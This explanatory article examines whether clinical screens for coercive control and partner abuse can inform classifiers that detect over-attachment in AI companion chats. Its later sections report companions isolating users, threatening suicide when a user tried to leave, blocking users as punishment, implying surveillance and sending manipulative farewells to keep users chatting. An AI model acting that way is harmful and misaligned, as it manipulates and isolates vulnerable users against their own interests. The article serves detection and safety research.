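# Using clinical relationship screening to detect over-attachment in AI companion conversations

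## What clinical screens do and what a companion transcript shows

AI companions are chatbots that people use for friendship, romance or emotional support. Some users form bonds with them that crowd out other people or the user's own judgement, and researchers want to detect this in the conversations before it does harm. Clinicians have long used short questionnaires to find people whose relationship with a partner involves control, excessive need or growing isolation, and they know a good deal about how such questionnaires go wrong. Someone building a classifier for companion chats (a program, now usually a prompted language model, that labels transcripts) might borrow from these questionnaires. Whether that works depends on what the questionnaires measure and what a chat log contains.

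### How a screening instrument works

A screening instrument is a short set of scored questions that separates people who need a fuller assessment from those who do not. It does not diagnose. The person answers each question, usually by picking one of a few graded options, and someone adds up the points. A total at or above a fixed number, the cut-off, counts as positive. Screens are cheaper, quicker and less invasive than diagnostic tests (Trevethan, 2017, *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values*), but they misclassify some people.

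To count the screen's mistakes, researchers separately give the same people the screen and the fuller assessment, which serves as the reference standard. For a relationship questionnaire, this standard might be a long interview with a trained clinician. Many researchers used to call it the "gold standard", but Trevethan notes that they increasingly avoid the phrase because the fuller assessment can be wrong too.

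Suppose 100 people take both. The numbers here are made up.

| | Interview finds the condition | Interview does not find it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen positive | 16 | 8 | 24 |
| Screen negative | 4 | 72 | 76 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the screen flags (16 of 20, or 80%). Specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged (72 of 80, or 90%). Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who are true cases (16 of 24, or 67%).

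People often confuse sensitivity with positive predictive value, since both calculations start from the same 16 people. Trevethan compares the error to reasoning that because dogs have four legs, an animal with four legs is probably a dog. Anyone deciding what to do about a flag needs the positive predictive value, which depends on how common the condition is. In the table, one person in five has it. Where the condition is rare, most of the same screen's flags are false alarms. Readers also can't work out one measure from another, so they learn very little from a developer who reports only one. Trevethan lists a shoulder-pain test with 96% sensitivity and 7% specificity, and a carpal tunnel test with 5% sensitivity and 98% specificity.

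Raising a screen's cut-off means it misses more true cases but wrongly flags fewer people. *People with diabetes need a lower cut-off than others for depression screening* gives results at every possible cut-off on the PHQ-9, a nine-question depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 27. A cut-off of 10 caught 100% of the depressed people in the sample and left 79% of the others unflagged. At 15 the figures were 74% and 93%, and at 20 they were 48% and 99%. The sensitivities move in steps of one twenty-third, which suggests the sample had only about 23 depressed people, so we shouldn't expect a perfect score elsewhere. As the title implies, a cut-off that suits one group can be wrong for another, and we have no reason to assume that one chosen for married couples will suit people who talk to chatbots.

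All of this assumes that the questions measure the right thing. Construct validity is whether an instrument measures what it is named for. A questionnaire with "dependency" in its title might measure loneliness instead, and its scores could still be consistent. Criterion validity is whether the scores agree with, or predict, an independent outcome, such as a clinician's judgement today or harm a year from now. The made-up table is evidence of criterion validity, with the interview as the criterion. An instrument can have one kind of validity without the other. For example, hours of chatting per day might predict distress fairly well and still be a poor measure of attachment.

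### Control, dependency and withdrawal

Coercive control is a sustained pattern of surveillance, isolation, threats and rule-setting that one partner uses to reduce the other's freedom. The sociologist Evan Stark, quoted in *The Measurement of Domestic Abuse*, says it also strips away the victim's "sense of self". Typical behaviours, according to *Public Understanding of Coercive Control in Northern Ireland*, include cutting a person off from friends and family, deciding where they can go and repeatedly putting them down. Coercive control can occur with or without physical violence.

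A single incident of coercive control can look trivial. *Coercive Control and Intimate Partner Violence* retells an example from a review by Hamberger and colleagues, in which a husband systematically beat his wife while telling her never to go against his will. Years after the violence has stopped, any sign of his disapproval may still frighten her, but a record of one of those later evenings might show only a frown. England and Wales made controlling or coercive behaviour an offence in 2015 so that the law would cover patterns, yet police officers still respond largely to separate incidents, according to *The Use of Chemical Control Within Coercive Controlling Intimate Partner Violence*. Anyone who scores chat messages one at a time could miss a pattern in the same way.

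Emotional dependency is an excessive need for a partner's presence and approval, with distress at separation and neglect of one's own interests. It can develop even if the partner has done nothing to cause it.

Social withdrawal is a lasting reduction in contact with other people. Depression, illness or a move to a new city can cause it, and it can happen to people who have no partner.

Control, dependency and withdrawal often occur together, and a controlling partner may deliberately cause the other two. The UK government's *controlling or coercive behaviour statutory guidance*, in a version since replaced, defines controlling behaviour partly as making someone dependent by isolating them from sources of support. But control is something a partner does, dependency is a condition of the person, and withdrawal is a change in how the person deals with everybody else. Someone can live under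 strict control and want above all to leave, or depend desperately on a kind partner who keeps urging them to see their friends. The three problems also call for different help, so a classifier that combined them into one score would leave its users unsure how to respond to a high one.

### Who uses AI companions

A chatbot can be a companion even if it was not sold as one. Character.AI is built around fictional characters and role-play, and Replika is a dedicated companion app, but a good deal of companionship now happens on general-purpose chatbots. *Large Language Lovers* (Lee, Bo and colleagues, 2026) examines a Reddit community of more than 75,000 members devoted to romantic AI companions, and most of the companions discussed there run on ChatGPT. *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship* (Lindahl, 2026) reports that many users of general-purpose tools turn to them for social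 and emotional support within a few days, some without intending to.

Estimates of how many people use AI companions depend heavily on how the pollster asks. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 and found that about half use chatbots and about a quarter use them daily. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) breaks the same survey down by purpose. Verasight's *Few Americans have used AI companion apps* (2026) is based on a poll of 1,000 adults. Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) counts anyone who had used a chatbot for at least one of seven purposes, including amusement. For young people, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 respondents.

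| Source | People surveyed | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | US adults | Using chatbots for companionship | 4% |
| Pew Research Center | US adults | Using chatbots for emotional support or advice | 10% |
| Verasight | US adults | Ever having used an AI companion app | 35% |
| Verasight | US adults | Being a frequent user of one | 8% |
| Elon University | US adult internet users | Any of seven personal uses in the past six months | 27% |
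| Gault, on Gallup's survey | Ages 15–22, 16 countries | Using AI as a companion | 33% |

Of the 27%, only 20% had turned to AI for companionship when lonely and 9% had used it for romantic chat, or roughly 5% and 2% of adult internet users. These figures are close to Pew's 4%. But 38% of the same users agreed that they sometimes chat with AI "just to feel less alone", so different wording nearly doubled the result within one survey. Together, these results suggest that between 4% and 8% of US adults use AI for companionship deliberately or regularly. Younger people probably do so more, since one in five adults under 30 gets emotional support from chatbots, according to Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026).

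None of these figures measures how many people are in trouble. In Gallup's survey, 93% of respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship. Respondents who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, but the researchers could not tell whether loneliness had led them to the AI or using the AI had made them lonelier.

### What over-attachment is

Over-attachment is an umbrella term for a bond with an AI companion that has become compulsive or exclusive, or that reduces the user's autonomy. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes these three qualities and calls the pattern emotional overreliance. A user whose bond is compulsive finds it hard to stop using the companion. In an exclusive bond, the user increasingly puts the AI ahead of human relationships. A bond reduces autonomy when the user hands important judgements over to the companion. Nguyen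 and colleagues avoided a threshold based on intensity alone because they would have had to decide how much emotional support from an AI is too much.

Frequent use does not meet this definition. *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (Youth AI Safety Institute, 2026) surveyed 1,211 Americans aged 9 to 17. It found that 47% of teenagers used AI at least weekly in their free time, but only 11% of teenage users enjoyed it "a lot". Of all respondents, 4% named ChatGPT as the one platform they could not live without.

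Affection for a chatbot does not meet that standard either. Of the companion users in Elon University's survey, 31% considered their chatbot a friend, yet 59% would rather talk to friends and family and only 11% would rather talk to AI. If they could no longer discuss personal matters with it, 36% would not miss it at all and 24% would miss it a lot. Personal disclosure is also common, and someone can confide in an AI for years and keep a full life. In the survey, 39% had told an AI things they would not tell other people.

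In Nguyen and colleagues' study, five annotators looked for 14 behaviours in 114 conversations donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika. They found at least one behaviour in 63.2% of the conversations, but this is not the rate of over-attachment. Two codes, for sharing one's private life and for treating the AI as a genuine companion, account for 1,065 of the 1,711 instances. The codes closest to compulsion and exclusivity were rare, with 16 claims of exclusivity, five statements of having no need to talk to others and one case of compulsive return. Users deferred to the AI on emotional judgements, which bears on autonomy, 87 times. The annotators found harm linked to the AI relationship in 10.5% of conversations, and the study treats harm as separate from the behaviours, none of which establishes it alone.

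### Asking a person and reading a transcript

A clinician screening for trouble in a relationship asks one person about the other, preferably without the other present. A classifier works from what both parties wrote, without any questions being put to either of them.

The operator, meaning the company that runs the companion, has the user turns (the person's messages), the companion turns (the AI's messages), the time of each and perhaps a memory, which stores details about the user for later chats. It has no record of the user's life outside the chat except what the user mentions. If a user has dinner with her sister and never mentions it, the log won't show it. The log may not even cover the user's whole relationship with the companion, since some of the people Lee and colleagues studied had moved a companion from one company's platform to another.

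Outside researchers usually see less. The Carnegie Mellon team that Lindahl describes is working from court documents and simulated conversations, because real chats are private. Nguyen and colleagues worked from donated chats, but only 63 of the 130 people in their initial sample supplied usable timestamps. Half of those 63 histories covered about two and a half hours or less, which is too short to show a lasting reduction in social contact.

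The hardest difference to correct for is that a transcript covers only what happened to come up. People normally answer every item on a questionnaire, so a "never" is informative. If a user hasn't written about losing sleep over the companion, he may be sleeping well, or he may not have thought it worth mentioning. Treating a missing answer as a "no" would make a screen look more specific than it is and hide the cases it misses.

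Clinicians ask in private because a partner who is listening can change the answers. In a companion chat, the partner is present throughout and writes most of the text. Companion turns in Nguyen and colleagues' data averaged 38 words and user turns averaged 20.5, so if the turns alternate, the AI wrote nearly two-thirds of the words. A user who writes "you're all I need" may be echoing something the companion has just written, or may be speaking as a character. The researchers set aside 41 of 155 transcripts because they consisted solely of role-play.

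A companion transcript has the advantage of preserving what the partner wrote, in order, whereas a clinician has to rely on one party's memory of it. Users may also be candid. In Elon University's survey, 73% said they are open and honest when they chat with AI, but only 31% had a lot of trust or complete trust that those chats are private. It is unknown how candid people would remain if they knew the operator was screening them.

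The operator is also an odd party to do the screening, because it runs the AI companion and has a financial stake in its use. A clinic has no comparable control over the relationships it asks about. Participants in Lee and colleagues' study found the companies' own interventions, such as new guardrails and the retirement of old models, more disruptive to their relationships than public opinion or their social circles.

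Nguyen and colleagues checked their classifiers against the majority view of three to five annotators who had read the same chats. Agreement with careful readers is useful, but the readers and the classifier can both be wrong about the person because they judge only the text. The people who donated the chats had earlier answered survey questions about how attached they felt. Those answers are closer to the reference standard a clinician would want because they come from asking the person directly.

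## Choosing a questionnaire for coercive control

A builder can borrow a clinical questionnaire's questions, which describe behaviour worth looking for, and the method researchers used to test them. Few questionnaires provide both for coercive control. Researchers have tested several short screens against longer questionnaires, but those screens mostly cover violence and insults. The questionnaires that cover control in detail are usually longer, and hardly any have a tested cut-off score.

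### Four short screens

The U.S. Preventive Services Task Force's *Final Recommendation Statement* (2025) recommends that clinicians screen women of reproductive age for intimate partner violence, which covers physical, sexual and psychological harm by a current or former partner. The questions must fit into an ordinary appointment, so the leading screens are very short.

HITS stands for Hurt, Insult, Threaten, Scream, and its four questions are about how often a partner does each of these. Answers run from 1 (never) to 5 (frequently), so totals range from 4 to 20. The usual threshold is 10.5, according to Weishut, Soffer-Elnekave and colleagues (2026), in *Translation and validation of the Hebrew HITS screening tool*. That is fairly high, since a partner who threatens frequently but never does the other three scores only 8. Of the 219 Israeli social work students and recent graduates who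 took the Hebrew version, 55 reported at least some abuse, but only three scored above 10.5. The researchers had no reference standard, so they couldn't tell how many of the other 52 should have screened positive.

The Woman Abuse Screening Tool (WAST) has seven or eight questions, depending on the version, each with three possible answers. Two questions concern tension and difficulty in the relationship, and the rest cover emotional, physical and sexual abuse, according to *Associations between domestic violence and psychosomatic symptoms and health behaviors during pregnancy*. The first two questions can be used alone as the WAST-Short, with each scored from 0 to 2. In *Video Consultations and Safety App Targeting Pregnant Women*, a woman screens positive if she gives the most extreme answer to either question or the middle answer to both.

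HARK (Humiliation, Afraid, Rape, Kick) has four yes/no questions about the past year, and one "yes" makes the result positive. Sohal, Eldridge and Feder (2007), in *The sensitivity and specificity of four questions (HARK)*, adapted it from an older American screen.

ACTS (Afraid, Controlled, Threatened, Slapped) is the only one of the four questionnaires with control in its name. In *Validity of the ACTS intimate partner violence screen in antenatal care*, Hegarty, Spangaro and colleagues (2021) tested the four ACTS questions with yes/no answers and with a five-point scale from "never" to "very frequently". They recommend the scale, on which a single answer of "rarely" counts as positive.

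| Screen | Women tested | Checked against | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HITS | 160 US military veterans | Self-report questionnaire | 78% | 80% |
| WAST | 5,604 in Canadian clinics and hospitals | Self-report questionnaire | 87% | 89% |
| WAST-Short, cut-off 2 | 592 pregnant women in Spain | World Health Organization questionnaire | 37% | 96% |
| HARK, cut-off 1 | 232 in London general practices | Composite Abuse Scale | 81% | 95% |
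| ACTS, five-point scale | 1,067 pregnant women in Australia | Composite Abuse Scale | 66% | 94% |

The figures for HITS and both versions of WAST come from an evidence review by Feltner, Peat and colleagues (2025), *Screening for Intimate Partner Violence and for Caregiver Abuse*. Studies have used different cut-offs for HITS, so the figures in its row may not apply to the 10.5 threshold.

A screen's accuracy varies greatly from one group to another, so it would be a mistake to pick the row with the best numbers. *Screening for intimate partner violence during pregnancy* reports a sensitivity of 91.4% and a specificity of 76% for the WAST-Short in Spanish primary care. *Domestic violence*, a guide for practitioners in South Africa, gives figures of 45.2% and 98% for that country. For the full WAST, *Breaking the Silence* repeats the 92% and 100% reported when the screen was developed, while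 Hegarty and colleagues cite a later review that found 47% and 96%.

The choice of people to test explains some of this. An early study of HITS compared women who identified themselves as survivors of abuse with other patients. Sohal and colleagues object that this doesn't show whether the questions can find abused women in an ordinary waiting room. Clear-cut cases make any screen look good, and they would do the same for a classifier tested only on transcripts that were either alarming or dull.

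The evidence includes very few men. Feltner and colleagues found only one study of men, which tested HITS on 53 emergency patients. HITS identified 30% of those who had suffered psychological abuse.

### How researchers tested HARK

Sohal and colleagues carried out the HARK study in Newham, a multi-ethnic part of east London with 51 general practices. They grouped the practices by number of doctors and by the share of south Asian names on the patient list, then selected practices at random from each group. They approached 24 practices, and 12 took part. Between May and October 2003, two researchers went to the waiting rooms and approached women who were over 17 and had been in a relationship in the past year. Those who agreed went to a private room and filled in both HARK and the reference standard themselves.

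That standard was the Composite Abuse Scale, a list of 30 things a partner may have done to a woman. Eight items make up "severe combined abuse" (such as rape, locking her in a room or keeping her from medical care), 11 are emotional abuse, seven are physical abuse and four are harassment. She rates how often each happened in the past 12 months, from 0 (never) to 5 (daily), and in this study a total of 3 or more counted as abuse.

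By that measure, 53 of the 232 women, or 23%, had been abused. With a cutoff of one "yes" answer, HARK identified about 43 of them and missed about ten. It also flagged about nine of the other 179 women, so 83% of positive results were correct. Requiring two "yes" answers cut sensitivity from 81% to 51% and raised specificity only from 95% to 98%. Requiring three cut sensitivity to 26%. The researchers recruited less than half of the roughly 500 women they had hoped for, so the 81% sensitivity estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 69% to 90%. They also concede that some of the nine apparent false positives may have been abused women whom the longer questionnaire missed.

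For coercive control, the restriction on who could take part matters more than the small sample does. For safety, the ethics committee allowed the researchers to approach only women who were on their own. They excluded 737 women as ineligible, 82% of whom had someone with them. A woman whose partner insists on coming to every appointment could not have entered the study. The ACTS researchers applied the same rule. The rule was surely right, but the women under the closest watch are probably under-represented in the accuracy figures for both screens as a result.

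The scoring also makes it impossible to tell how well HARK detects control. The Composite Abuse Scale includes items about control, such as trying to keep a woman from her family or refusing to let her work, but it combines their scores with those for other kinds of abuse. The 81% therefore applies to partner abuse as a whole. If most of the 53 women had been hit or humiliated, HARK could reach that figure while missing nearly everyone whose partner controlled her by other means.

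A "true case" in these studies is also usually someone who scored high enough on a longer questionnaire. Only one of the 17 accuracy studies that Feltner and colleagues reviewed used an interview as its reference standard. In the HARK and ACTS studies, each woman answered the screen and the reference standard in one sitting, so she could withhold the same information on both.

### What the short screens leave out

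Hegarty and colleagues developed ACTS partly because they thought neither WAST nor HARK captures coercive control. In *Design and Development of a Suite of Intimate Partner Violence Screening*, O'Campo, Velonis and colleagues (2021) describe a Canadian screening app they based on HITS. They judged that HITS could not identify coercive and controlling behaviour or sexual violence, so they added questions to cover them.

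The review *Evaluation of the measurement properties of intimate partner violence screening instruments* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) disagrees with the ACTS paper and lists HARK as covering controlling behaviour. But HARK's questions are about humiliation and other emotional abuse, fear, forced sex and physical injury, and none mentions rules, monitoring or isolation. The review also lists the short Psychological Maltreatment of Women Inventory as not covering control, although it has a subscale for domination and isolation. The ACTS paper therefore seems to be right that HARK does not cover controlling behaviour.

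HARK's question about fear would probably identify many women whose partners control them, but miss a large minority. Someone living under threats and rules is likely to be afraid, and Hegarty and colleagues themselves count the fear question as a strength of the older screens. But some controlled women don't report much fear. McLindon, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Development and Validation of the Psychological Abuse in Relationships Scale*, asked 765 Australian women who had recently experienced psychological abuse how each behaviour had made them feel. Among those whose partner had tried to keep them from friends or family, 80% felt at least moderately controlled but only 57% felt at least moderately scared. Among those whose partner had kept track of where they were, the figures were 77% and 62%.

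Adding a single question about control doesn't solve the problem either. The ACTS item asks about a partner who controlled the woman's daily activities *or* put her down, so a "yes" may mean only that he insulted her. The item identified 46% of the women whom the Composite Abuse Scale classed as abused in any way when they answered on a five-point scale, and 32% when they answered yes or no. The number of women who reported this behaviour rose from 44 to 81 when they could answer "rarely" or "sometimes" instead of "yes", but everyone saw the yes/no version first, and seeing the question again may explain part of the rise.

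The Canadian app WithWomen has a clearer question, about whether a partner controls whom a woman sees, where she goes, what she does or what she wears, but its scoring removes much of the benefit. Answering "Frequently" to this question adds three points, and the app labels any total from 0 to 4 "Healthy". A woman whose partner frequently controls all of this, and who frequently feels uncomfortable speaking or acting around him, scores 4. If she reports nothing else, the app displays a message that there are few or no safety concerns in her relationship. O'Campo and colleagues set the points according to how severe each kind of violence was, so control without violence will always score low.

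### Questionnaires that measure control

Researchers who study coercive control use longer questionnaires, and they haven't agreed on one. In the studies collected by *The Trauma and Mental Health Impacts of Coercive Control*, the domination and isolation subscale of the Psychological Maltreatment of Women Inventory was the most common, with 17 uses, followed by the revised Controlling Behaviours Scale with seven.

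| Instrument | Items | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Indian National Family Health Survey questions | 6 | Jealousy, accusations of infidelity, friends, family, whereabouts, money |
| Women's Experience with Battering scale | 10 | How the woman experiences being battered |
| Psychological Maltreatment of Women Inventory, short form | 14 | Psychological abuse, with a subscale for domination and isolation |
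| Psychological Abuse in Relationships Scale | 20 | Severe psychological abuse (7), coercive emotional abuse (5), restriction and isolation (5), financial abuse (3) |
| Controlling Behaviours Scale | 24 | Economic, threatening, intimidating, emotional and isolating control |
| Coercion in Intimate Partner Relationships scale | 202 | Demands (48), threats (31), surveillance (13), responses to demands (16), with most items asked about both partners |

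Women's Experience with Battering is consistent and short, according to *The psychological subtype of intimate partner violence*, but it deals more with the woman's experience than with particular acts, which are what someone reading a transcript needs. The Controlling Behaviours Scale lists acts, such as checking up on the other person's movements, and the version that *Coercive Control and Intimate Partner Violence* uses rates each from 0 (never) to 4 (always). The six yes/no questions from the Indian survey also cover acts, including whether a husband stops his wife from meeting her female friends and whether he insists on always knowing where she is. *Predictors of spousal coercive control and its association with intimate partner violence* adds up the answers to get a score from 0 to 6, which grades the intensity of control without dividing women into cases and non-cases.

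The Psychological Abuse in Relationships Scale has cut-offs, but its developers set them by consensus and describe them as preliminary. The cut-offs are also very low. Two points on the isolation items are enough to meet the cut-off, and reporting that a partner was jealous and possessive "a few times" in a year scores two points. McLindon and colleagues haven't yet tested sensitivity and specificity, and they couldn't have calculated specificity from their sample because every woman in it had reported psychological abuse.

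The longest instrument, the Coercion in Intimate Partner Relationships scale (CIPR), is based on the clearest definition of control. The psychologists Mary Ann Dutton and Lisa Goodman proposed that in coercion, one partner makes a demand, attaches a threat to it, and then checks whether the other has complied. For example, a man might tell his girlfriend to drop a friend, warn her that he'll hurt her if she doesn't, and then read her text messages. The CIPR has a subscale for each of these three steps, and another for how the target responds, such as by arguing back. Wilson and Timmons Fritz (2021), in *Psychometric Properties of the Coercion in Intimate Partner Relationships Scale*, describe it as the only known instrument that measures all four.

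The researchers gave the scale to 541 people, most of them recruited through an online marketplace for paid tasks, and the items grouped together largely as the theory predicts. People who reported more coercion also had more symptoms of post-traumatic stress and depression. Stability over time was weaker. When 42 students retook the scale two weeks later, their new scores for coercion by a partner correlated at 0.62 with their first scores. The scale has no cut-off score, and the researchers want a shorter version.

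Two details raise doubts about applying the scale to chatbots. First, scores for coercion by a partner correlated slightly more strongly with physical violence by that partner (0.71) than with a rival checklist of controlling behaviour (0.68). This may mean that controlling people are often violent, but it also means that the evidence for the scale comes largely from relationships in which partners may use physical force to back up their demands. Second, the study excluded anyone in a long-distance or online relationship, so it offers no direct evidence about control that one partner exercises entirely through text.

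### A two-question screen for phones and email

The nearest clinical precedent for digital behaviour is a Madrid study, *Validation of a cyberbullying questionnaire as a screening tool* (Hernández García, Pichiule Castañeda and colleagues, 2021). It analysed 477 telephone interviews with women aged 18 to 29 who had had a male partner, or contact with a former one, in the past year. The two questions were whether she had felt harassed or overwhelmed by his texts or emails, and whether she had felt overwhelmed because he controlled her calls or messages. An answer of "sometimes" or more often to either counted as positive.

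The reference standard was a 26-question survey of psychological, physical and sexual violence. Unusually, researchers had earlier checked the survey against in-depth interviews by two psychologists, finding a sensitivity of 80.4% and a specificity of 90.0%. The survey identified 51 women as abused. The two questions identified 24 of them and wrongly flagged four other women, for a sensitivity of 47.1%, a specificity of 99.1% and a positive predictive value of 85.7%.

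The screen's sensitivity was much higher among women aged 18 to 24 (62.5%) than among those aged 25 to 29 (21.1%), although the older group included only 19 abused women. The researchers recommend the screen for the younger group. They also stress that it classified 93.5% of all the women correctly, but abuse was uncommon in the sample, so a screen that flagged nobody would have been right about 89.3% of them.

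The 47.1% is the share of partner violence cases that the questions detected, not the share of digital control cases. The researchers used digital control as a sign of partner violence in general, so a missed case might be a woman whose partner hit her but did not control her digitally. Nobody checked the questions against a fuller assessment of digital control. The questions also depend on the woman feeling harassed or overwhelmed, and the researchers point out that young people often mistake control for attention and care. A classifier that relied on users' complaints would have the same weakness.

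The team also chose the scoring rule and measured its accuracy on the same 477 women, so the published figures are probably somewhat too high. They report openly that they first counted "rarely" as a positive answer, then switched to counting it as negative after seeing that the first rule lowered overall accuracy.

### What to take from each

The CIPR is the best source for content, though a builder should use its structure and leave out most of its 202 items. The demands, threats and surveillance it covers are acts by one party toward another, and all of them can appear in writing, whether or not a language model can control anyone. They also occur in an order that a reader can follow across a series of messages.

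The six Indian survey questions and the five isolation items of the Psychological Abuse in Relationships Scale add short, concrete wording about friends, family and whereabouts. McLindon and colleagues dropped other items from that scale, including threatening to leave, withholding affection as punishment, threatening suicide to control the woman, and telling her that she couldn't take care of herself without her partner. These items are still worth considering for chat logs, because the reason for dropping them was that they fitted poorly into the statistical groupings among women abused by human partners. A builder can use the ACTS question on control after splitting it in two.

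HITS could help find insults and threats, but it and HARK cover little about control, and the WAST-Short covers nothing about it. Li and colleagues recommend against using HARK, along with 13 of the other 17 instruments they assessed, mainly because the evidence that its questions cover what they should is weak. Under the guideline they followed, 30 experts should review an instrument's content. None of the studies in their review met that requirement, so their recommendation is only weak evidence against HARK in particular.

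HARK is still the best model for a validation study. Sohal and colleagues gave the same people a short measure and a much fuller one, and published the results at every cut-off. The ACTS study adds accuracy figures for each question, which a builder will need in order to tell whether a code for control detects control or just rudeness. The accuracy figures don't transfer, since HARK's 81% was measured using four particular questions that women answered alone in a private room in Newham. The lesson from Madrid is to fix the scoring before looking at the results, or to test the revised rule on new people.

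## Applying coercive control when the partner is a language model

A builder can use the Coercion in Intimate Partner Relationships scale to look for demands, threats and surveillance in a transcript, but finding them would not show that a chatbot controls anyone. The scale is designed for relationships in which one partner wants something and can hurt the other for refusing. A language model gains nothing when a user obeys it, and a companion that only chats can't punish anyone outside the chat. Some parts of coercive control still apply to companions, while others apply only to the operator or have no counterpart.

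### How coercion works between people

In *Development and Validation of a Coercive Control Measure for Intimate Partner Violence*, Dutton, Goodman and Schmidt (2005) worked out the theory behind the scale's sequence of demand, threat and checking. They distinguish coercion from force. A man who locks his wife in a room uses force, because she has no choice. If he threatens to take the children unless she gives up her job, he coerces her, because she can refuse, though she may lose the children. The threat works only if he has the power to punish her or withhold something she values, and she believes he will use it.

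Dutton and colleagues call the groundwork for coercive control "setting the stage". A partner may create weaknesses in the other person or exploit existing ones, wear down resistance, or encourage attachment. Past violence also sets the stage, so a woman may later comply even when her partner has made no threat and does not particularly want to control her.

Evan Stark's account is broader. In a 1995 passage that Dutton and colleagues quote, he describes an "ongoing strategy of intimidation, isolation, and control" that extends to sexuality, material necessities, work, family and friends. He gives the loss of liberty as much weight as the trauma of violence. Together, the two accounts give us seven parts of coercive control to check against a companion and its operator.

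| Part of coercive control | Companion | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Gains nothing from obedience | Gains from continued use and payment |
| Surveillance | Asks questions and can seem to know the answers | Records every message, but not to check obedience |
| Threat and fear | Can write threats that frighten | Can change or end the relationship, usually without demanding anything |
| Punishment | Insults, coldness or blocking, all within the chat | Can restrict access |
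| Deprivation of resources | No counterpart | Can charge for the companion or withhold it |
| Isolation | Can run down other people in writing | May gain if the user has fewer alternatives |
| Barriers to leaving | Pleading and guilt | Holds the chat history and the companion's memory |

### What companions do

*Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) gives the most detailed accounts. It draws on interviews, averaging 66 minutes, with 16 people from seven countries who had begun romantic relationships with AI companions as young adults. Thirteen participants also shared chat excerpts they had chosen themselves. Chen and Hiniker recruited on Reddit, RedNote and Discord and contacted some people who had posted publicly about their relationships, so the study can show that a behaviour happens but not how common it is.

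*The Dark Side of AI Companionship* (2024) covers far more conversations in less depth. It draws on 35,290 conversation excerpts from 10,149 Replika users, according to Iyer's *New Research Sheds Light on AI 'Companions'* (2025). The 2024 paper sorts Replika's harmful behaviour into 13 types and six categories. Control falls under "relational transgression", the category for messages that break the spoken or unspoken rules of a relationship. This category accounts for 25.9% of the harmful behaviour.

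The 25.9% is a share of the harmful behaviour, not of all Replika chats, and the category also includes disregard, manipulation and infidelity. A companion that brushes off a user's bad day counts towards that share, so the figure is a poor measure of how often Replika's messages were controlling.

AI companions can do little surveillance. Dutton and colleagues' surveillance items include opening a partner's mail, going through receipts and checking the car's odometer, none of which a chatbot can do. When one of Chen and Hiniker's participants visited her boyfriend's city, she got phone notifications from her companion asking where she was and why she was with someone else. But the companion probably had information about him only because she had mentioned him. She had also found that it reacted better when she called him "my boy best friend", a label that would be less likely to deceive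 a jealous husband.

Dutton and colleagues count the appearance of surveillance as surveillance. One of their items describes a partner who didn't need to check and "just acted like he/she knew". A chatbot can easily give that impression. Iyer reports that 4.1% of Replika's harmful behaviour fell under privacy violations, which include messages implying it was monitoring the user without consent.

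A companion's threats can frighten a user who knows the companion isn't real. A woman using Character.AI told her companion that she was going to a party in a dress, and it told her to change because she would attract attention. When she later tried to break up, it wrote that it would kill itself. Dutton and colleagues' scale includes suicide threats, and in their model a threat works because the target believes the partner may carry it out. The woman was frightened even though she knew the character wasn't real, because suicide is "not a light topic to talk about". She told Chen and Hiniker that she is now scared to try another AI relationship.

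Most of the other threats on the list have no equivalent. A companion that can only chat could do perhaps four of the 31 things: humiliate the user, scare them, leave the relationship and threaten suicide. Hurting a pet, getting someone deported or making them lose their job requires a body or some social or legal standing. This could change if a companion had access to a user's email or bank account.

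The punishments that remain depend on the user's attachment. Another participant told Chen and Hiniker that her AI boyfriend would angrily block her during arguments and that she then had to win him back, which would hurt only someone who wanted him back. A husband can control a wife who stopped loving him years ago, but a user who stops caring about a companion can delete the app. It is therefore hard to see how a companion could control someone who isn't already dependent on it.

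Deprivation of resources has no real counterpart either. *Defining Relationship-Based Deceptive Patterns* (Hiniker, Chen and colleagues) combines interviews with romantic users, the full ChatGPT histories of 85 teenagers and young adults, and a researcher's test conversations with Character.AI personas. Some chatbots asked users to do chores to earn money for the chatbots, and to change schools so that they could be closer together. Money and schooling both appear among the demands in Dutton and colleagues' scale, but the chatbots had no way to take a user's wages or car keys.

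Isolation is the part of coercive control that applies best to a language model, since it can be done with words alone. One chatbot complained that parents "always get in the way and ruin the fun" and suggested running away. Another told a user that ghosting can be "a necessary boundary" and helped write a message to end contact with someone. That might have been good advice, depending on who the other person was. Hiniker and colleagues also list "I'm here to listen and support you" as an example of isolating, which seems too broad. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants told her companion she wanted to go out and talk to people, and it agreed that she should, adding that "until then, you always have me". A code for isolation should apply only when the companion discourages contact with other people, not when it merely offers its own company.

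### Manipulative goodbyes

A woman who leaves an abusive partner can lose her home, her income or her life, whereas leaving an AI companion takes a few taps, so the main barriers are emotional. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants was about to delete Replika when its farewell made her second-guess the decision. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) provides the best measurements of this kind of pressure, from a study of what happens when a user says goodbye.

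The researchers audited six commercial apps. In each conversation, GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges, then sent a preset farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers collected 200 replies per app and coded each for six kinds of manipulation. No human user wrote the farewells, although the abstract calls them "real farewells". The replies were real outputs of the apps.

| App | Manipulative replies |
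|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The 37.4% average excludes Flourish, a wellness app. Including it lowers the average to 31%. Most of the manipulation was milder than coercion. The most common kind, in about a third of the manipulative replies, made the user feel that they were leaving too soon. The closest to coercion was "physical or coercive restraint", where the companion wrote as if the user couldn't leave without its permission. It appeared in 13% of the manipulative replies, or about 5% of all replies from the five apps. The audit used fresh conversations or new accounts, and companions' messages to someone they have chatted with for a year could be quite different.

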